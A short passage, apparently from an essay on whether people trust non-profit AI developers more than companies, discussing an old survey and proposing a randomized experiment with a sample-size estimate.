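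People therefore showed no special trust in non-profits. The differences between individual companies were larger, since more than four in ten people had no confidence at all in Facebook. But the survey is old, and OpenAI was then little known and had not yet adopted a profit cap. Respondents may have judged organisations more by how familiar their names were than by how their owners made money.

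Researchers could separate these effects with an experiment. They would describe the same imaginary AI developer to everyone, but randomly tell each person that it was a non-profit, a company that capped its investors' returns, or an ordinary company. Reliably detecting a rise in trust from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 people per group. The researchers should also ask how much people would pay for the service or which model they would choose, because contract failure theory depends on how buyers spend their money.
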